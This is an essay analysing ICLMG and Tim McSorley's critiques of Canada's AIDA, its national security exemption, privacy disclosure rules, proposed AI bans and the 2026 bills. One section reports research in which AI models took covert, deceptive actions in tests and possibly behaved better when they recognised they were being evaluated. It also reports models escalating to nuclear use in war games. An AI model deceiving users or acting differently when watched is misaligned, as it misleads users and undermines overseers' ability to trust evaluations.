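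McSorley told MPs that the brief contained specific examples of the harm this lack of regulation can cause. Its section on the exemption lists worrying uses, such as predicting terrorist activity and sorting travellers by risk, but describes no case of a privately built tool harming someone. The brief's clearest Canadian example is the RCMP's use of Clearview AI, but that belongs to the argument about subsection 3(1), because the RCMP was not on the list in 3(2).

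The official transcript (House of Commons, 2023) shows that no MP asked McSorley about subsection 3(2), so the hearing produced no defence of it.

### Reasons for an exemption

The department's guide explains why AIDA left out government institutions but doesn't discuss subsection 3(2). It says that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms places stricter obligations on government than on business, and that the Treasury Board, which sets rules for the federal administration, already has a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. These are reasons to treat an agency differently from a company, but they don't explain why a company should be exempt from its duties when its customer is CSIS. The directive also exempts national security systems, as the joint letter of June 2023 noted. People would also struggle to bring a Charter challenge against surveillance they don't know about.

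Secrecy is a better reason for the exemption. AIDA required public descriptions of high-impact systems, and the minister's amendments would have let the AI and Data Commissioner enter a company's premises, copy data and test its systems. An intelligence service has good grounds for keeping its tools off a public website and limiting who can inspect them. The government could have exempted secret tools from publication and had someone with a security clearance inspect them, while still requiring the company to test for bias.

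ICLMG's brief proposed part of such an arrangement. The Commissioner would report confidentially to the minister on matters unfit for publication, with a summary for Parliament. Confidential reports on national security would also go to NSIRA and the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians.

Supporters of an exemption can also argue that the agencies already have a reviewer. McSorley's claim that the exempted systems would face "absolutely no independent regulation or oversight" is wrong if taken literally, because NSIRA can examine how CSIS uses a tool and the Privacy Commissioner can also investigate, as the Clearview case showed.

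But McSorley was talking about systems that private companies develop, while NSIRA reviews agencies, mostly after they have acted. Those reviews are no substitute for requiring developers to test a product for bias before anyone uses it. His claim would have been well supported if he had said that no AI law would apply to the developer.

Deleting subsection 3(2) would not have created the independent oversight McSorley wanted either. The AI and Data Commissioner was to be an official in the industry department, which also promotes the AI industry. McSorley objected to this in the same statement, and ICLMG wanted an independent officer of Parliament instead.

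The minister's list of high-impact uses left another gap because it covered tools for peace officers, a category that includes police but generally not CSIS employees. A CSIS tool for analysing phone records might have fitted none of the seven classes, in which case the company would have avoided the main duties even without the exemption.

In March 2024, the *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024), signed by ICLMG and its allies, proposed wording that would apply AIDA to "commercially-acquired" products under the agencies' direction or control. It also proposed a high-impact class for tools that assist CSE, CSIS or the armed forces. This was a better amendment than deleting 3(2), although the signatories still wanted AIDA withdrawn.

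### Sections 47 and 48 of the privacy act

McSorley also objected to two sections of the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, another part of Bill C-27. Section 47 let a company give someone's personal information to a government agency without consent if the agency "suspects that the information relates to national security", defence or international affairs. Section 48 let the company do so on its own initiative, based on its own suspicion. Both sections also allowed companies to collect and use information for this purpose.

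He contrasted this with section 45, under which a company could volunteer information about a breach of the law only if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had broken the law, was breaking it or was about to. A bank clerk who notices a customer sending money to relatives in a war zone, for example, may have no reason to think the customer has broken any law, but could easily suspect that the payments "relate" to international affairs. ICLMG wanted both sections removed or, failing that, limited to disclosures based on reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an imminent threat.

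The brief overstated section 47 by saying that an agency could get information "solely" because of a suspicion. The text that ICLMG reproduced shows that the agency also had to identify its lawful authority to obtain the information. The power was not new, either. At the end of the hearing, the committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, asked how section 47 differed from the existing law, PIPEDA. McSorley replied that "in fact it is the same", and that Parliament should not carry a bad exception into a new law. That position is reasonable, but his opening statement had not mentioned that the rule already existed.

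### Whether to withdraw AIDA or amend it

In March 2023, well before the hearing, ICLMG published a letter urging party leaders to vote against AIDA at second reading, when the House approves a bill in principle. The House passed the bill at that stage on 24 April. By the time McSorley testified, 45 organisations and experts had signed another joint letter against AIDA. Asked to rate it from one to ten, he gave it "a two". None of the other witnesses at the hearing rated it much higher, and Andrey's "maybe a three" was among the better scores.

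McSorley said the government had developed AIDA without proper public consultation. Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal MP, told witnesses at the same hearing that the bill had gone through "so much consultation over four years" with companies, civil society and academics. The government held more than 300 meetings about the bill, but 216 of them were with business and nine were with civil society.

They were also partly talking about different things, since Gaheer meant the whole bill, most of which concerned privacy, while critics complained that the government had consulted hardly anyone outside the AI industry before introducing AIDA. Balsillie and colleagues thought the most troubling failure was the lack of meaningful consultation with Indigenous peoples. They cited the Assembly of First Nations, which had called the exemption for defence, CSIS and CSE "chilling".

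ICLMG's practical argument for withdrawing AIDA was that the committee couldn't repair it. The coalition expected the most important changes, such as applying the act to government or creating an independent regulator, to go beyond what a committee may amend. Its ninth recommendation still asked the committee to create such a regulator, though ICLMG said it was making such suggestions only in case AIDA went ahead.

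Other witnesses, such as Alexandre Shee, thought the act was flawed but that MPs should amend and pass it. Andrey proposed fixes in case AIDA moved forward, including a wider definition of harm and a commissioner independent of the minister. Andrey also argued that businesses would adopt AI more readily if they knew the law had made it safe to use. Champagne warned in his letter to the committee that without AIDA, AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada "for many more years", and that it would be hard to change people's expectations once the technology was everywhere.

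When Liberal MP Tony Van Bynen worried about falling further behind, McSorley replied that AIDA's regulations would not be ready until 2025 anyway, so the government could use the time to consult and start again. He also rejected the government's voluntary code for generative AI as a substitute for law ("Very simply, no"). His timetable for starting again was too optimistic, because a new act would need regulations too, and officials could hardly finish them before Parliament had agreed on the act.

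The committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause, paused in May 2024 and met on it only once more, in September, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker. The bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, so Parliament never decided whether to keep subsection 3(2). The government brought back privacy reform in June 2026 as Bill C-36, but there is no AI act in the title recorded by the Parliament of Canada (2026).

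Champagne's warning about delay has proved more realistic than McSorley's hope for a quick restart. The loss of AIDA changed little for tools built under CSIS's direction, which the act would have exempted anyway, but it matters more for tools sold to the RCMP. Under the minister's amendments, a company would have had to test facial recognition for bias before selling it to the police, which would have partly addressed the concern McSorley raised before the ethics committee in 2022.

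## What McSorley and ICLMG want from a new AI law

After AIDA died, the government began work on a national AI strategy and took public comments from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 160 civil society organisations and experts signed an open letter against this "national sprint", as Carolino reported in *People’s Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation* (2026). They complained that industry dominated the government's task force and that a month was too short for the people AI affects most to take part.

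ICLMG and other groups launched their own People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026. Anyone could contribute, and submissions could be as informal as notes from a neighbourhood discussion or as formal as an expert analysis. In ICLMG's announcement, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), McSorley said that police and security agencies increasingly rely on AI to "supercharge surveillance" and even "claim to predict future behaviour". He said these tools are too often biased, and that the communities they affect must have a say in possible safeguards.

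On 30 March the organisers sent 65 submissions to Prime Minister Mark Carney, the industry minister and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). The government says its own consultation drew more than 11,000, although the organisers object to its use of AI to assess them. The organisers' submissions are more useful as policy proposals, because 65 are too few to show what Canadians think about AI.

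Some of those proposals conflict. Several submissions raised the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police. Anyone who thinks it should have told them wants companies to volunteer more information to the authorities, but ICLMG argued in 2023 that Bill C-27 would make such disclosures too easy.

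### Rules for companies and the state

ICLMG made its own submission on 23 March. ICLMG's *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes nine recommendations. It is a coalition document, but it repeats much of what McSorley told MPs about AIDA.

The coalition wants AI legislation to cover companies and public bodies, including police and intelligence agencies, with no exemption for national security. This goes further than deleting subsection 3(2) of AIDA, because CSIS would have duties when it used a tool, as would the company that built it. ICLMG would let the regulator require its staff to hold security clearances so they could inspect tools that the public can't see.

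ICLMG also wants the law to recognise harm to groups, whereas AIDA defined harm as something that happens to an individual. Suppose a border agency's risk software flags people from one community for extra questioning slightly more often than others. Each traveller loses ten minutes, which is hardly an injury, but the community learns that the state regards it as suspect. AIDA's rules on biased output might have covered this example because they dealt with discrimination. They would not have covered damage to collective privacy or union rights, which ICLMG, following LEAF, also wants to include. A law on group harm would have to specify who can complain on a group's behalf, which is difficult when members disagree.

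ICLMG wants Parliament to define terms such as "high-impact system" in the act itself. Cabinet could later add categories and extend the list of banned uses. This is consistent with the coalition's objection to Cabinet's power to add exemptions under AIDA, because the powers it proposes would only let Cabinet make the law stricter.

ICLMG wants an independent regulator to enforce the law. Cabinet would appoint the regulator after consulting opposition leaders, and the House and Senate would both have to approve the choice. ICLMG doesn't want the AI minister or the industry department to run consultations, draft the law or enforce it, because their job is to promote the industry.

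### The federal AI Register

In 2022 McSorley asked for a public directory of the tools that federal agencies use. The government has since started an AI Register, which ICLMG calls "an interesting example" of what transparency could look like. But the Register is still in early testing and draws mainly on information that agencies have already published, including their privacy impact assessments. ICLMG repeats McSorley's 2022 complaint that agencies skip some of these assessments and keep others secret, and it names the RCMP and CSIS among those that have skipped them.

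The Register is therefore least reliable for the tools that worry ICLMG most. It would probably have missed the RCMP's use of Clearview AI. ICLMG wants to require every agency to report its AI tools proactively. That would help, but an agency willing to skip a privacy assessment might also skip the report, so someone independent would still have to check.

### The ten uses ICLMG would ban

Eight of ICLMG's ten bans follow the list of prohibited practices in the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024. ICLMG removed much of the language allowing exceptions, which European civil liberties groups regard as loopholes, and added two bans of its own.

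| Use ICLMG would ban | Limits in the EU AI Act | What ICLMG changed |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | Applies only where significant harm results or is likely | Dropped the harm threshold |
| Exploiting age, disability or socio-economic circumstances to distort behaviour | Same threshold | Dropped the harm threshold |
| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Exempts some labelling and filtering of data, including by police | Dropped the exemption |
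| Social scoring that leads to worse treatment | Applies only if the treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from | Left out both conditions |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Exempts tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts | Dropped the exemption but kept "solely" |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | No exception | Nothing |
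| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exempts medical and safety uses | Dropped the exemption |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Exempts searches for certain victims and missing people, serious threats, and suspects in serious crimes | Dropped all three exemptions |
| Decisions about people's lives, such as immigration status, benefits or health | No general ban; stricter rules for many such systems | Added the ban |
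| Decisions about deploying or controlling autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which excludes military systems | Added the ban |

The change to live biometric identification matters most. Under the EU Act, police can scan faces in a public place to find a missing child, normally after a judge or an independent authority approves. ICLMG would forbid this. Police can't search for one child this way without scanning everyone who walks past, so a city that wants to use the exception has to install the whole system, which police then have available for other purposes. This is the best argument for a ban without exceptions, and it fits McSorley's view that security powers outlast the emergency that produced them. But such a ban also means that police will sometimes fail to find a child whom the cameras would have found.

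Some of the other exceptions are much easier to defend. Without the medical exemption, the ban on inferring emotions could stop an autistic employee from using a tool that helps them read their colleagues' faces. Without a harm threshold, the ban on manipulation might cover a shop that uses AI to decide when to show customers a false "only two left" message. The message is dishonest, but not serious enough to be on the same list as autonomous weapons.

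Other parts of the list are weaker than ICLMG's own arguments. The ban on crime prediction keeps the word "solely", so police could probably avoid it by adding other evidence, such as an old arrest. Many of the predictive tools McSorley complained about in January would stay legal. The ban on biometric identification covers only "real-time" use for law enforcement, although ICLMG's 2022 brief also counted searches of stored images as surveillance. The ban wouldn't cover Toronto's mugshot searches, and CSIS could argue that it gathers intelligence rather than enforcing the law. The scraping ban is stricter, since nobody could build a database like Clearview's even to identify exploited children.

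ICLMG's proposed ban on AI decisions about people's lives is the hardest to interpret. It covers "health-related decisions, etc." but doesn't make clear whether a doctor or an immigration officer could use AI and then decide for themselves. In his foreword to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon praises a Halifax cardiologist whose software diagnoses heart murmurs in newborns and could spare parents months of waiting. A ban on deportation orders issued by software is easy to justify, but few people would support it if it also covered the cardiologist's tool.

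### What the studies of AI models found

To support its proposed ban on AI control of weapons, ICLMG cites a study in which, it says, models were prone to use nuclear weapons "95 per cent of the time" in simulated war games. That wording is misleading. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran the study, had three language models play 21 games against each other. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. A game with a single strike after many turns counts towards the 95%, so the figure doesn't mean the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

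Payne's result is still a good reason not to let a language model decide when to escalate a war. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons in general, because the software that guides a drone to a target may have little in common with a chatbot playing a head of state.

ICLMG also writes that a September 2025 study, which it cites alongside a post on X, shows every major company's models "deliberately" lying to users. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, put models in artificial situations designed to bring out covert behaviour, so the study can't show how often models deceive ordinary users. Training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers warned that the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised it was being tested. That warning supports ICLMG's point that safety training might teach models to hide deception.

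People who worry about losing control of advanced AI often cite research like this, but ICLMG uses it to argue that AI tools are inaccurate and misleading. Neither its submission nor McSorley's launch statement discusses loss of control or human extinction. He doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about either risk, so his views on them are unclear.

### The case for lighter rules

The government's main worry is that Canada uses too little AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) warned that slow adoption could drive talent and startups abroad and leave critical parts of the industry under foreign control. In its strategy, released on 4 June 2026, the Government of Canada reports that only 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. It wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, and hopes that AI will help raise GDP by 3%, or nearly $200 billion.

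Industry objects to another AIDA on the grounds that a strict law would push companies out. Ariel Laver, a technology lawyer at Fasken, said some in the industry thought AIDA might have been more restrictive than the EU's law. He thought a "middle power" like Canada would struggle to keep AI companies if it had the strictest rules, as Mach reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026). Max Jarvie, a lawyer at another firm, thought the government had deliberately left a gap in the rules on developing AI so that Canada could stay at the forefront. He called this a trade-off because the law would have to deal with harms after they happened.

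This is a reasonable argument against heavy duties on every developer, but it is weaker against ICLMG's bans. Solomon's foreword also praises software that maps soil so that farmers can use less fertilizer, and nothing on ICLMG's list would affect it. Apart from the ban on AI decisions about people's lives, the list would not restrict most business uses.

The government also plans to work with police and intelligence agencies to test and deploy Canadian AI for preventing fraud and extortion, cyber defence, "threat detection" and data protection. ICLMG's bans would not stop a program that looks for malicious code on a government network. But "threat detection" could also mean software that picks out dangerous people, in which case the two sides disagree. The government's examples show why agencies should be able to use AI, but not why they need an exemption.

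### Whether a ministry that promotes AI can regulate it

In the strategy, the Government of Canada argues that it doesn't have to choose between safety and growth, because people won't use AI they don't trust. In one survey, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. If the government is right, a minister who wants more people to use AI also has a reason to make it safe. That minister's staff would also understand the technology.

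The argument works best for harms that customers can see. If a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, parents hear about it and the company loses users. But a person wrongly flagged as a threat by an intelligence agency's software may never find out, and nobody stops using AI because of it. A minister judged on AI adoption has little to gain from looking for such mistakes, so ICLMG's case for an independent regulator is strongest in national security.

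### What the government has decided since

The government has not introduced a successor to AIDA. It chose "a more targeted policy framework" over a single AI law, according to Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), and followed its national AI strategy with two bills in June.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details.

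Bill C-36 would replace the main privacy law for companies. It includes rules on automated decisions and fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Gowling WLG (2026). The bill would not govern how the RCMP or CSIS uses AI. It covers personal information that organisations handle in commercial activities, along with some employee data (Hicks Morley, *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). In its strategy, the government promises only to keep reviewing the Privacy Act, which covers its own use of personal information and was already under review when it answered the facial recognition report.

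One new commission would enforce both bills. In September Solomon promised a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026). A separate commission would give ICLMG some of what it wanted, but would also take over enforcement of company privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner, who is already independent of the government. The privacy rules may not take effect until about 2030 (Parliament Audit, *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026).

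Solomon has continued to talk about safety. In September he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on the issue (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). In November he called the safety of Canadians and their data the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). Neither bill gives him or the new commission a way to apply that priority to the security agencies.

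McSorley does not appear to have responded publicly to the strategy. In its response to Bill C-34, ICLMG welcomed online safety rules but objected that the bill would broaden the definition of terrorism and could lead platforms to censor dissent. In a mid-year update that McSorley signed with his colleague Xan Dagenais, ICLMG (2026) said it would spend part of the rest of the year "addressing the lack of regulation on the use of AI in national security".
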